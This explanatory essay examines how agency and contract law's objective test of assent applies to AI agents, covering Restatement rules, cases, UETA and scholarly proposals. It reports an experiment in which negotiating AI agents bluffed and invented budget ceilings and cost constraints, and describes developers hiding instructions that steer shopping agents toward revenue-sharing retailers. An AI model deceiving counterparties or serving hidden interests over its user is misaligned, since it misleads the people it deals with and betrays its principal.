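# Objective manifestation of assent in agency law and the outputs of AI systems

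## How agency law finds assent in words and conduct

Agency law is the part of the common law that decides when one person's acts legally count as another's. Companies depend on it for everything they buy or sell, because they can act only through people. American judges determine assent objectively, by asking what a reasonable observer would have understood from a person's words and conduct, not what the person privately meant. This test developed around dealings between people, but lawyers now have to apply it to AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a language model, that negotiate or buy with little human review. Lawyers disagree about whose assent, if anyone's, the software's words and clicks express.

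The standard summary of agency rules for humans is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors. Courts often quote Restatements and some adopt them outright, though a Restatement is not itself law. Judge Messano (2021) noted in *Gayles v. Sky Zone Trampoline Park* that New Jersey's highest court has adopted this one.

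Most rules of agency law involve a principal, a legal agent and a third party. Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, gives the example of a student who applies to rent an apartment from the building's manager. The owner is the principal, on whose behalf and under whose control the manager acts. The manager is the legal agent, who has agreed to act for the owner. A legal agent must be a person, not a program. The student is the third party, the outsider who deals with the legal agent.

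### What counts as a manifestation

Nearly everything in the Restatement depends on "manifestations", which § 1.03 defines in one sentence: "A person manifests assent or intention through written or spoken words or other conduct." *The Double Doctrine Agent* (Wade 2007) points out that the previous Restatement, of 1958, used the word without defining it. Comment b to the new section, which Wade quotes, describes a manifestation as "conduct by a person, observable by others, that expresses meaning". The relevant state of mind is that of whoever observes the conduct or hears about it later. The drafters add that one piece of conduct may contain several manifestations, made to different people and with different legal results, so it is always useful to ask who observed the conduct and what legal result someone claims.

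Silence can also manifest assent. Under comment b, a person who stays silent affirms the inference others will draw if a reasonable person, in all the circumstances, would have spoken up to reject it. Suppose a shop owner stands by every week while an assistant orders stock from the same supplier in the shop's name. Both the assistant and the supplier can reasonably infer from the owner's silence that the owner assents to the orders.

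A reservation that someone keeps to himself changes nothing. Wade concludes that the authority a principal gives a legal agent does not depend on the principal's unexpressed wishes or mental state. But under § 2.02(2), which Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025) reproduces, a legal agent who knows what the principal meant must follow that meaning, even if a stranger would have read the words differently. The reasonable-person standard applies only when the legal agent lacks that knowledge. The test is therefore objective in the sense that a private meaning has no effect unless the other side knows it.

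### Creating the relationship and giving actual authority

Under § 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency begins when the principal "manifests assent" to another person's acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the legal agent "manifests assent or otherwise consents so to act". The wording for the legal agent is slightly broader, which leaves some room for consent shown in another way. Kleinberger nonetheless applies a reasonable person's reading to both parties. If Rachael writes to Sam asking him to sell her land, and Sam puts up a "For Sale" sign, he has consented by his conduct.

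Words or conduct can count as assent even if the other party misread them, as long as the misreading was reasonable. In Kleinberger's example, Henry II cried out in exasperation for somebody to rid him of Thomas Becket, and four barons killed the archbishop. If they reasonably took the outburst as a request for murder, which one may doubt, they acted as the king's legal agents, even though he later protested that he never meant it.

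The parties also do not have to think of their arrangement as agency. Wade recounts a 1981 Minnesota case in which the grain company Cargill had financed a local grain elevator called Warren. The contract required Warren to get Cargill's permission before declaring a dividend or making any capital improvement above $5,000, and Cargill's officials inspected the books and pressed their recommendations on Warren. After Warren failed, owing local farmers $2 million, the court held that Cargill had manifested consent by directing Warren to carry out its instructions. Cargill was therefore Warren's principal and liable for the debt.

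How much a legal agent may do depends on authority, not on the agency relationship alone. The first kind of authority is actual authority. Under § 2.01, a legal agent has it when, at the time of acting, he or she reasonably believes, "in accordance with the principal's manifestations to the agent", that the principal wants the action taken. Under § 3.01, the principal creates this authority through a manifestation that, "as reasonably understood by the agent, expresses the principal's assent" to the action.

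To have actual authority, an agent must reasonably believe, based on something the principal said or did, that the principal wants the act done. Open Casebook gives the example of an assistant whose employer hands over five dollars and asks for a cup of coffee, and who instead buys a $12,000 Italian espresso machine on the employer's account. The assistant probably lacks actual authority, because the request cannot reasonably be read that way, however sincere the assistant's belief. An assistant who buys a $5 coffee because of a magazine article about what bosses like also lacks actual authority, since the belief, reasonable or not, does not come from anything the employer said or did.

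Real cases are less clear-cut. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009), which Open Casebook also prints, Frank Koricic signed the papers when his elderly mother entered a nursing home. He had signed medical forms for her for years, always after talking them over with her. One of the new papers was an agreement to arbitrate any dispute, marked at the top as not a condition of admission. Nebraska's Supreme Court held that Koricic had authority to sign the papers required for admission but not the optional arbitration agreement.

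### Apparent authority

Apparent authority protects third parties, who usually cannot know what passed between principal and legal agent. Under § 2.03, it is a power to affect the principal's legal position that exists when a third party "reasonably believes the actor has authority" and the belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". Under § 3.03, the manifestation must convey that someone else may act with legal consequences for the person making it. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual and apparent authority both require a reasonable belief that goes back to the principal, but the legal agent must hold that belief for actual authority and the third party for apparent authority.

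Many claims of apparent authority fail because the belief in the agent's authority is not traceable to anything the principal said or did. In *Caribbean Sun Airlines Inc. v. Halevi Enterprises LLC*, Justice Traynor (2025) considered a $7 million loan note that Alan Boyer, a financial adviser who hoped to buy two Miami charter airlines, had signed in their names. Boyer showed the lender's representative around the airlines' offices, said that he "runs the place", and supplied board minutes naming him president, which an airline officer later testified were forgeries. The trial court gave judgment against the airlines for about $4.1 million plus nearly $21 million in interest, but Delaware's Supreme Court reversed. Boyer's statement and the documents he supplied could not create apparent authority because they came from him, not the airlines. Traynor accepted that the airlines had made a manifestation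 of their own by giving Boyer access to their premises, records and bank accounts. But bookkeepers and personnel staff get the same access, so a lender could not reasonably infer from it a power to pledge the company's assets.

*CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a 2006 federal case from Massachusetts, raised the same problem over an email address. DeMott sets out the facts in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. CSX, a railroad company, sold railcars it had taken out of service. It received an email from Albert Arillotta, who said he was from "interstate demolition and recovery express" and wanted to buy cars for scrap. After some telephone calls, CSX sent sales forms to Interstate Demolition. Arillotta went to CSX's yard, dismantled the cars and took them away. His check for the invoices, which totaled $115,757.36, bounced.

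By the time CSX went to court, Interstate Demolition no longer existed, so CSX sued Recovery Express, which had shared its offices with Interstate and had let Arillotta use an email address on its domain. CSX could not show that Recovery Express had received the cars or any money from them, so its claim depended entirely on agency. It could not show actual authority, because Arillotta held no position at Recovery Express and CSX had no evidence that he reasonably believed he could buy on the company's behalf. The shared office, telephone and fax numbers did not help it show apparent authority, because CSX had learned of them only from Arillotta, and perhaps only after the sale.

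The email address was better evidence because Recovery Express had assigned it. DeMott treats the assignment as a real manifestation by the alleged principal. But an address on a company's domain shows only some association with the company, and the user could be its president or a tenant in its building. The judge wrote that if an address were enough, every employee "down to the night watchman" could make the contracts that a president makes. The judge compared an address to a business card or letterhead. In DeMott's view, a job title is different because it indicates what sort of business its holder may do. Recovery Express won without a trial.

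DeMott compares it with *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), in which the third party won. Edison's company was hiring singers for "tone test" recitals, at which audiences compared a live voice with a recording of it. The company's agent had permission to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but hired singers on the trade's ordinary terms, which had no such condition. The singers did not know about the restriction, and the court held the company to the ordinary terms. The company had put the agent in a position that normally carries the power to hire singers, and an undisclosed limit could not take that power away, even though the recitals were novel.

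Someone who has made no manifestation may still be liable under a separate rule, estoppel (§ 2.05), if they intentionally or carelessly caused the third party's mistaken belief, or knew of the belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. Estoppel has a wider reach, but the third party must also prove a justified and detrimental change of position.

### Four manifestations to keep apart

An ordinary purchase through a legal agent can involve four separate manifestations, and much confusion comes from treating one as another.

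| Manifestation | Who must make it | Whose reasonable understanding counts | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal to legal agent: "act for me" | The principal | The legal agent's | Actual authority, and the principal's half of the agency relationship |
| Legal agent back to principal: "I will" | The legal agent | The principal's | The other half of the relationship |
| Principal to third party: "this person acts for me" | The principal | The third party's | Apparent authority |
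| Assent to the contract: "we have a deal" | Each contracting party, directly or through a legal agent | The other contracting party's | The contract itself |

In *Gayles*, a mother named Joan Tongol took ten children to a trampoline park for her son's birthday. At a computer screen, she ticked boxes certifying that she was the parent of every child listed or held a power of attorney, and giving up the right to sue in court. One of the guests, a boy, broke his leg. Judge Messano accepted that the boy's mother had made Tongol her agent for the limited purpose of taking him to the park, and nobody doubted that Tongol had ticked the boxes. But the boy's mother had not communicated with the park or engaged in any "expressive conduct" that the park could have relied on. Tongol's own certification could not substitute for that, especially as she had signed for ten children with eight different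 surnames and the staff had asked her nothing. The waiver therefore did not bind the boy or his mother.

Assent to a contract is a question of contract law, while an agent's authority is a question of agency law. Kleinberger illustrates the difference with a dispute over an oral contract that a clerk supposedly made for an employer. The plaintiff must prove that the clerk said certain words and that those words count as the employer's under agency law. The words must also amount to agreement under contract law, so a clerk with full authority who says only "let me think about it" has not formed a contract.

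### The same test in contract law, and its limits

Contract law also judges assent objectively. American law students learn this from *Lucy v. Zehmer*, which Virginia's highest court decided in 1954. Over drinks at Zehmer's restaurant, Lucy offered $50,000 for the Zehmers' farm. Zehmer wrote an agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant check, and he and his wife signed it. He later said that he had been drunk and joking, and had only wanted to make Lucy admit to not having the money. The court enforced the sale because Zehmer's conduct would have seemed serious to someone in Lucy's position. The two men had discussed the terms at some length, and Zehmer had rewritten the agreement to include his wife.

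Later courts have said the same of statements that sounded like jokes at first. Hall Approved's edited version of the Washington State opinion *Barnes v. Treece* concerns an offer that made its audience laugh. The court upheld the contract because the speaker's later statements and conduct would have led a listener to take the offer seriously. The speaker's "real but unexpressed state" of mind was immaterial. Wording can also show that a speaker has not yet agreed. The study guide PastPaperHero gives the example "subject to a final written agreement", in contrast to "looks good", which may pass for acceptance.

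The first limit on the objective test is that it does not protect a party who knows the other is not serious. In *Lucy*, the court found that Lucy believed the deal was serious and had a reasonable basis for believing it. By the next day he was arranging for his brother to put up half the money, and he then hired a lawyer to check the title. If he had known that Zehmer was joking, he could not have enforced the paper, even if it would have looked serious to an observer. Apparent authority has a similar limit, because § 2.03 protects a third party who "reasonably believes" that the agent has authority, and a third party who knows the agent lacks it does not meet that requirement.

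Contract law also requires a minimum of intention. Under § 19(2) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, conduct manifests assent only if the person "intends to engage in the conduct" and knows, or has reason to know, that the other party may infer assent from it. A man who mumbles "I accept" in his sleep has not manifested assent, and neither has a woman whose hand someone else drags across the signature line. A harder case is an auction-goer who waves to a friend. He meant to wave, so the result depends on whether he had reason to know that the auctioneer would take it for a bid. Section 19(2) requires only an intention to do the act, not an intention to make a contract. In Lucy v. Zehmer, Zehmer meant to write and sign the paper and had reason to know how Lucy would take it, so it did not matter whether he meant to sell the farm.

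## The view that AI output is the deployer's own assent

One view, older than AI agents, is that assent expressed through software belongs to whoever uses the software. A bakery that sets a program to reorder flour has ordered the flour, just as if its owner had written to the mill. On this view, an AI agent's messages bind its deployer, the person or firm that uses it in its own dealings, because the deployer chose to deal with others through the agent.

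### A program as an instrument

Deborah DeMott, the Reporter who drafted the Restatement (Third), applied this view to software in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. Both a principal and a legal agent must be a "person", which for DeMott means someone or something that can hold legal rights and owe obligations. Companies and governments qualify, but ships do not. Maritime lawyers speak of a "ship's agents", and some rules make the ship itself liable, but a ship does not appoint or direct the lawyer who defends it in court. A computer program is not a person either, so agency law treats it as an instrumentality, a tool whose operations count as the conduct of the person using it. DeMott groups it with typewriters, calculators and fax machines.

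This test has little to do with intelligence. A legal agent needs only minimal physical and mental ability, so a teenager can bind an adult principal to a contract that the teenager could not make alone. A program cannot be a legal agent, however well it negotiates.

An employer can sometimes escape liability for harm an employee causes on a "frolic", the old legal word for a private detour from the job. A program has no private business to pursue, so DeMott concludes that if it malfunctions, even in a way nobody expected, agency law treats its user like the user of any other faulty machine. Whether every resulting deal stands is a separate question of contract law.

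DeMott wrote that about programs that acted within fixed limits. She reaches the same conclusion about present AI agents in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). Mik (2026), in a review of the article titled *A Warning on Agentic AI*, quotes her description of agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". In her view, it is the legal agent of neither, even though it can finish tasks without continuous supervision. A legal agent consents to the role, owes the principal loyalty and must pay for certain losses, which requires assets of its own.

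She also warns against borrowing pieces of agency law because the word "agent" appears in both fields. For example, the law treats a principal as knowing facts that its legal agent knows, if they matter to the agent's duties. If AI agents were legal agents, the law might treat a deployer as knowing every relevant fact its software had processed. DeMott sees some advantage in this because it could simplify lawsuits about opaque systems. Mik is more doubtful because the rule developed around human memory, and it is hard to determine what a neural network "knows" or to extract it.

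DeMott does allow for apparent authority, which could make a person liable for holding out a "non-person tool" in dealings with outsiders. Mik replies that this may be redundant, since the user of a tool is liable for it anyway. Apparent authority also presupposes that the third party distinguishes a representative from the person it represents. A customer typing to a shopping bot on Amazon's website probably thinks of the bot as Amazon. A belief about authority is even less likely when the software works out of sight or two AI agents deal with each other. Mik seems right about the ordinary case. The doctrine might still be useful where a shop's website presents a chatbot that another company runs, because the shop could then deny that it was the user.

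### What the electronic-commerce statutes add

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has enacted, covers automated contracting. Its § 2(6) defines an "electronic agent" as a program or similar automatic tool that starts an action or responds to an electronic record, wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". Despite its name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. As DeMott points out, the Act's definition of "person" does not include electronic agents, and the official commentary describes them as machines and tools.

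Suppose the bakery's program detects overnight that flour is running low and sends an order to the mill, whose own program accepts it. Both programs are electronic agents under § 2(6), so under § 14 they can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Section 14 also lets a person form a contract by dealing with a program, for instance by clicking a button that the person is free not to click and has reason to know will complete the purchase.

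Section 14 rules out the objection that everyone was asleep, but a contract still seems to need somebody's intention. According to the official comment, "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine", so the bakery's intention came earlier, from setting up the program and leaving it running. Under § 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and under the comment to that section, a person's acts include the operations of that person's electronic agent.

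The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, but only if the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not explain what makes an action attributable, so the mill would have to rely on UETA, contract law or agency law to establish that.

A language model that bargains over price and delivery easily fits the definition in § 2(6), since it acts without an individual's review. UETA's drafters foresaw programs that learn from experience, and their comment leaves courts free to read the definition accordingly. The comment on intention is harder to apply. A reorder program sends the order that somebody wrote into it, but an AI agent may offer a warranty that nobody programmed or thought of. It is then less obvious that an intention to give the warranty "flows from"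 anything the deployer did.

### Assent that someone else answers for

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, answer that the deployer need not have had the warranty in mind. They argue that intent in contract law serves to separate promises that courts will enforce from talk that they will not, and that the law has never used it to describe what goes on inside a mind. *Lucy v. Zehmer* shows that outward conduct is enough to establish intent. Whatever produces the words of assent therefore does not need a mind, as long as the assent is attributable to a party who can bear responsibility for it. For an automated system, the decision to deploy it for transactions supplies the intent.

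This view fits well with § 19(2) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which requires an intentional act and reason to know that others may take it as assent. A firm that connects an AI agent to its sales inbox does so intentionally and has reason to know that customers will read the replies as the firm's offers.

Gervais and Nay separate attribution from status, the question of whether AI systems should have rights or legal personality. They would deny AI systems personhood but still give legal effect to what the systems do. They compare AI systems to corporations, which have no minds but to which courts routinely attribute intent. The comparison supports part of their case, because it shows that the law can bind an entity to an intention assembled from outside it. But a corporation is already a legal person, and the intentions that courts attribute to it have traditionally come from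 people who work for it. With an AI agent, the software produces the words, and critics call it a fiction to attribute them to the deployer.

Up to this point Gervais and Nay could agree with DeMott, and they also describe AI as an instrument through which a party performs its duties. They differ from DeMott on which rules connect the instrument to the deployer. Gervais and Nay call AI systems "non-personal agents" and apply the doctrines of authority to them. They argue that a firm that tells its system to "negotiate the best available terms" has given it actual authority, because such a broad instruction would reasonably lead an agent to believe that it could commit the firm. A firm that presents a chatbot to customers as its representative has created apparent authority.

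The argument from actual authority does not quite fit § 2.01 of the Restatement, which depends on what the legal agent itself reasonably believes. Gervais and Nay deny that their theory needs AI systems to have minds, so they must ask what a reasonable agent would have believed on reading the same instructions. A judge could answer that question from the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer or developer gives a model), but a court that adopted this new test would be extending § 2.01. Apparent authority is easier to apply to AI systems because it does not depend on the agent's beliefs.

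The choice also affects outcomes, but only when the AI agent agrees to something outside its limits. Gervais and Nay make validity depend partly on whether the system acted within its authorized scope, whereas a tool such as a typewriter has no authority to exceed. Both theories give the same answer for a deal that the deployer plainly wanted.

Gervais and Nay think more autonomy strengthens the case for binding the deployer. Someone who delegates discretion normally bears the risk of how it is used, and deployers usually understand their systems better than the other party does. The second reason is persuasive when a bank's chatbot talks to customers, but much weaker when a customer sends an AI agent to bargain with a bank.

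### Two experiments on purposeful behavior

Gervais and Nay support their theory with two experiments on whether AI agents behave in ways that courts normally read as intentional. In the first, an AI agent had to build a working web server with a login system despite four kinds of fault in the test environment: software packages were missing, file permissions were denied, network ports were already in use, and configuration files became corrupted partway through. Over 50 trials, which varied the order and severity of the faults at random, the agent never replaced its goal. It sometimes gave up, but when it did, it named the obstacle. It rarely just repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of fault were active, apparently because small repairs would not work and it had to start again with a different approach, such as another programming language.

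The second experiment is closer to contract law. Two AI agents negotiated a software license 100 times. The buyer's agent had instructions to limit the cost, keep the terms flexible and get access to the source code. The seller's had instructions to maximize revenue, protect the company's intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a playbook. Every negotiation ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half of the permitted rounds, and the agreements contained terms that were not in the instructions. The agents also bluffed by opening with extreme prices, inventing budget ceilings and claiming cost constraints that their instructions did not mention. Gervais and Nay say the agents made such misstatements consistently, but they do not report a count in their results.

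These were controlled tests, and Gervais and Nay do not present them as typical of all AI systems. They also disclose that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments with minimal human steering. They treat this as another example of autonomy, but it is also a reason to replicate the experiments, since an AI system first graded the AI behavior.

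Even at face value, the results bear on only one part of the objective test. They make it plausible that someone reading the negotiation messages would take them for serious offers and acceptances. The server trials are weaker evidence of this, because persistence is evidence of purpose, and a program can persistently pursue a purpose without promising anything. The agreement in all 100 negotiations could come from skilful compromise or from a tendency to say yes.

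Neither experiment could show that the messages were anyone's assent, because there was no real buyer or seller for the two agents to bind. The same transcript could come from a software company's sales system or from a student's laptop with the company's name typed into the prompt, but only in the first case would the company have done anything to make the words its own. Boyer, the would-be airline buyer in *Caribbean Sun*, was convincing, but his performance gave him no authority because it did not come from the airlines. Likewise, evidence that a firm is answerable for an AI agent has to come from what the firm did, such as installing the agent, giving it an account or telling customers to deal with it.

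### Which person's instrument?

Unlike a typewriter, which has one user at a time, an AI agent may write under the influence of several companies and a customer. *Agents Aren't Agents*, by Inyoung Cheong and colleagues, lists them: a trainer produces the model, a host gives it system instructions, a developer wraps it in further prompts and tools, and a user types a request. The developer's instructions can override the user's for safety or security. It is therefore fair to ask why the output, if it is somebody's own assent, should be the user's.

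In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) calls developers "shadow principals" because they have a persistent, extensive and largely hidden influence over an AI agent that supposedly acts for its user. Lee argues that agency law has no adequate way to deal with them, but favors adapting its tools rather than abandoning them. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, describes how a developer can use instructions that the shopper never sees to make a shopping agent favor retailers that share revenue with the developer.

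Influence or profit alone does not make anyone a principal under existing law. DeMott discusses *Batzel v. Smith*, in which a company had paid $8,000 to sponsor a website that published a defamatory email. The site's operator was not the sponsor's legal agent because the sponsor, though it hoped to benefit, had no right to control what the site published. A developer often has far more control than the sponsor had. In this respect it is closer to Cargill, which became a principal by controlling the Warren grain elevator, even though it never accepted the label. Unlike software, however, Warren was a company that could consent to act for Cargill.

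The developer's hidden role matters less to contract formation than it first appears, because the objective test depends on what the other party could observe. Suppose that a shopper named Ana tells an AI agent to buy a kettle, and it places an order in her name and with her card. The retailer has seen conduct that it can reasonably trace to Ana, and nothing from the company that trained the model. A secret instruction to prefer certain shops doesn't change the retailer's reasonable understanding, just as the Edison company's secret payment rule didn't change the singers'. Ana may have a good complaint against the developer, but that is a dispute between the two of them. The answer might differ if the retailer had paid for the secret instruction, because it would then know something about the order that an innocent seller would not, and the objective test gives less protection to people with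 such knowledge.

Who the deployer is can also depend on the service. Cheong and colleagues imagine a traveler who asks an airline's AI agent for a flight under $300. The airline has deployed the software, so the traveler is at best a third party dealing with the airline, however helpful the software may seem. They also imagine LitAI, a literary agency that uses AI to pitch novels to publishers. The author is the principal and LitAI is the legal agent. Cheong and colleagues reject the idea that the software could be a subagent, a legal agent's own helper, because a subagent must be answerable to the principal and must put the author's interests before LitAI's. They conclude that LitAI would have to take full responsibility for what its software does. This moves responsibility from one person to another and gives none to the software, so it is compatible with the instrumentality view. It also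 shows that "whoever uses the system" is sometimes a company and not the individual typing the request.

### The Ninth Circuit on AI agents and computer access

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit had to choose whether an AI assistant's actions were those of its user or its developer, though in a different area of law. *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI* concerned Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in Assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. In March, a trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending, to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store.

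The appeals court lifted the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. The court relied on how the Assistant works. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026), and so treated the user as the one who had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of a criminal statute could expose ordinary users to prosecution for directing an AI agent.

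This sounds much like DeMott, and it picks the user over the developer. But the ruling concerns the meaning of "access" in a computer-crime statute and its California counterpart. It does not decide who makes a contract when an AI agent clicks "buy", and it would not bind a court facing that question. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort. The decision was also preliminary. On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest bid to block the Assistant and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

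The reliance on where the software runs may not last. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that AI agents increasingly run on their providers' computers, and that the court left open whether a provider that controls an agent could itself be entering the sites the agent visits. Wu proposes that when the agent is doing what the user asked, the provider should presumptively share the user's permission to enter, but should lose that protection when it uses the visit for its own purposes. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much providers do for their users, and thinks that a provider who crosses some still undefined line will become the legally relevant actor.

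Wu's question would also be useful in contract cases, but mainly for dividing responsibility between Ana and the developer. The kettle's seller sees an order from Ana's account and cannot tell for whom the software is acting. The Ninth Circuit likewise left Amazon a remedy tied to the user's account, confirming in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access to its site through the terms of service its users accept.

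## Whether an AI system can manifest assent of its own

The instrumentality view treats an AI agent's messages as the deployer's assent, but some scholars have asked whether the assent could belong to the AI system instead. One argument that it could is that courts look for assent in words and conduct, and an AI agent that receives an offer, replies "agreed" and places the order has done everything an observer could have seen a person do. Zehmer's private thoughts made no difference to the sale of his farm, so it seems odd to disregard an AI agent's "agreed" because it may have no private thoughts.

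Both agency law and contract law require more than the appearance of assent. Section 1.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency refers to a "person", which a program is not, and § 19(2) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts requires an intentional act. Anyone who argues that an AI system can assent has to overcome both requirements.

An AI system's assent could have two different legal effects. The system might agree to act for its deployer, as a building manager agrees to act for the owner, and its contract with an outsider would then bind the deployer. Or it might agree to the contract for itself, and would then owe the money or the goods itself.

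### Programs as legal agents

Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, argue that a program could act for its operator as a legal agent. They start from the puzzle that the owner of a shopping website does not know the terms of each sale when it happens. Critics had argued that the objective theory cannot help here, because nobody can reasonably take an owner to assent to deals the owner neither knew of nor could predict. Chopra and White reply that a program can be autonomous without being unpredictable, just as a good employee makes decisions without asking the boss and still stays within known limits. In their view, a program has to behave erratically before it becomes unreasonable to think that its operator assents to the result.

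They nonetheless think agency law would handle this better, since it already has rules on when one actor's deal binds another. The program would have authority to make any contract that the operator permitted and that it had the means to conclude. They use the objective theory to answer the objection that a program lacks the mental capacity to exchange promises. If a seller's program emails the buyer the correct details and updates the seller's records, it has shown all the "intentional" states that a court needs. Philosophers call this taking the "intentional stance," which means attributing beliefs and goals to something because that is the best way to make sense of its behavior.

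One answer to the rule that only persons can be legal agents is the Roman slave, who was not a legal person but could make contracts for his master. The example proves that a legal system can let a being without legal personhood bind someone else, but not that American law has done so. Slaves were also human beings who understood what they were buying, and nobody asked for their consent to the role. A rule modeled on Roman slavery would therefore abolish § 1.01's requirement that the agent manifest assent or otherwise consent, rather than show that software can meet it.

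This is a proposal to change the law, as Chopra and White partly acknowledge. Existing law requires a legal agent to be of sound mind, which means understanding the nature of the act. They accept that courts would have to adapt that doctrine. They expected the view of programs as tools to survive for some time on grounds of "convenience and justice".

The main attraction of Chopra and White's proposal is that it would spread risk differently. If a program is a mere tool, its operator bears the loss from its erratic behavior. If it is a legal agent, the operator can disown a deal that falls outside its actual and apparent authority. The outsider then cannot sue the program, as he could sue a human who claimed authority he lacked, because the program is not a legal person. Chopra and White think this matters little, since people seldom rely on that kind of claim, and the outsider might still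 sue the program's designer. They conclude that contracts alone give no reason to make programs legal persons. Their later book, *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, goes further and argues for the legal personhood of artificial agents.

### Algorithms as constructive agents

*Algorithmic Contracts* (Scholz 2017) concludes that contracts chosen by a "black box" algorithm, whose process people cannot follow in advance, are probably unenforceable under present law. Contract law requires assent to a contract with particular terms, but a firm that deploys such an algorithm has a general wish to make good deals. Scholz argues that if the firm's instruction amounts to "buy whatever serves our interests", the firm has not shown an intention to be bound by any particular purchase.

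Scholz proposes treating these algorithms as "constructive agents". Lawyers call something "constructive" when the law treats it as something it is not. She accepts that algorithms are not persons and cannot be ordinary legal agents, but would apply agency rules to determine what the company using them intended and knew. The company would have to authorize a deal in advance or ratify it, which means accepting it afterwards with knowledge of what was done. She expects ratification to be the usual route, because a company cannot foresee everything its algorithm will do. To show that it intends to be bound, a company could run a second program that reports on the first in real time, insure against unexpected actions by the algorithm, or have a human approve each transaction.

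This too is a call for reform, and its diagnosis of present law seems too pessimistic. Section 19(2) does not require a firm to foresee every term, and UETA § 14 allows contracts whose terms no individual has reviewed. Scholz replies that UETA's purpose was to put electronic contracts on an equal footing with paper ones, and that enforcing a contract simply because it is electronic would defeat that purpose. She describes the Act's general aim fairly but gives little weight to what § 14 provides. Her three kinds of proof are also uneven. If a human approves each deal, the human has assented and the puzzle does not arise. An insurance policy suggests that the firm expected mistakes, not that it agreed to be bound by them.

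Scholz applies the theory to The DAO, an investment fund run by computer code, which launched in June 2016 with $150 million from the public. A hacker exploited weaknesses in the code and drained $50 million. In her view, the law could recognize the code as an agent able to bind the investors. They should then not get their money back, and the hacker could have sued them for breach if the code had failed to pay. She calls this position "rather harsh" but thinks it would make people more careful with their code. Her theory gives an algorithm a role in forming contracts, but the assent still belongs to the investors rather than the code, as it belongs to the company in her other examples.

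### An AI system as a contracting party

Linarelli (2019), in *Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Contract*, goes further than either. He imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a human's, that makes contracts on its own account. The rule that legal agents must be persons would then be irrelevant, because the AGI acts for nobody else. It would still need to be able to hold rights and owe debts.

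Linarelli argues that contract law already contains a version of the Turing test. In Alan Turing's test, a human judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. A court applying the objective theory likewise considers only a party's outward words and conduct. Linarelli illustrates this with John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese receives notes in Chinese under the door and follows English instructions for composing replies that convince the people outside that the writer understands Chinese. Searle wanted to show that running a program is not the same as understanding, but Linarelli thinks that only the notes matter for contract law.

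Linarelli finds support in the rules on mental capacity, emphasizing that courts judge incapacity from behavior. But under those rules, a lack of understanding can matter even when no one else could have seen it. Section 15 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts lets people with a mental illness escape a contract if they could not reasonably understand it, or if they could not act reasonably and the other party had reason to know of their condition. Only the second ground depends on what the other party had reason to know. A person who seemed well but did not understand the transaction can therefore sometimes undo it, though not if the terms were fair and the other party has already performed without knowing of the condition.

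Linarelli would require an AGI not only to converse convincingly but also to weigh gains against losses, keep track of what it owns, detect cheats, and respond to trust and reputation, or at least to simulate these abilities. He also concedes that it could acquire legal rights and liabilities only through a statute or some other explicit recognition, perhaps with compulsory insurance or money held in escrow. His claim about existing law is therefore only that the objective theory would not prevent lawmakers from recognizing AGIs. In 2019, Linarelli thought AGI was a long way off. Language models have since become fluent negotiators, but fluency does not give an AI system any property from which an unpaid seller could collect.

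### Consent to act for someone else

Most AI agents work for somebody, so the more pressing test is the second half of § 1.01, which requires that the legal agent "manifests assent or otherwise consents so to act". When Ana tells her AI agent to buy a kettle, it might reply, "Sure, I'll take care of that." A human helper who wrote those words would have accepted the role. If a court ignored the word "person" in § 1.01, would the AI agent's reply also satisfy the test?

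Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, would say that an AI system cannot manifest assent of its own, because software "cannot have a consensual relationship with a human". They point out that people build software, often for others to deploy, and that it starts working without agreeing to anything. The phrase "otherwise consents" doesn't change this, because it allows consent to take other forms but still requires consent. A human who consents takes on obligations, and it is hard to see what obligations an AI agent takes on by not refusing a task, even if its ability to refuse looks a little like an ability to withhold consent.

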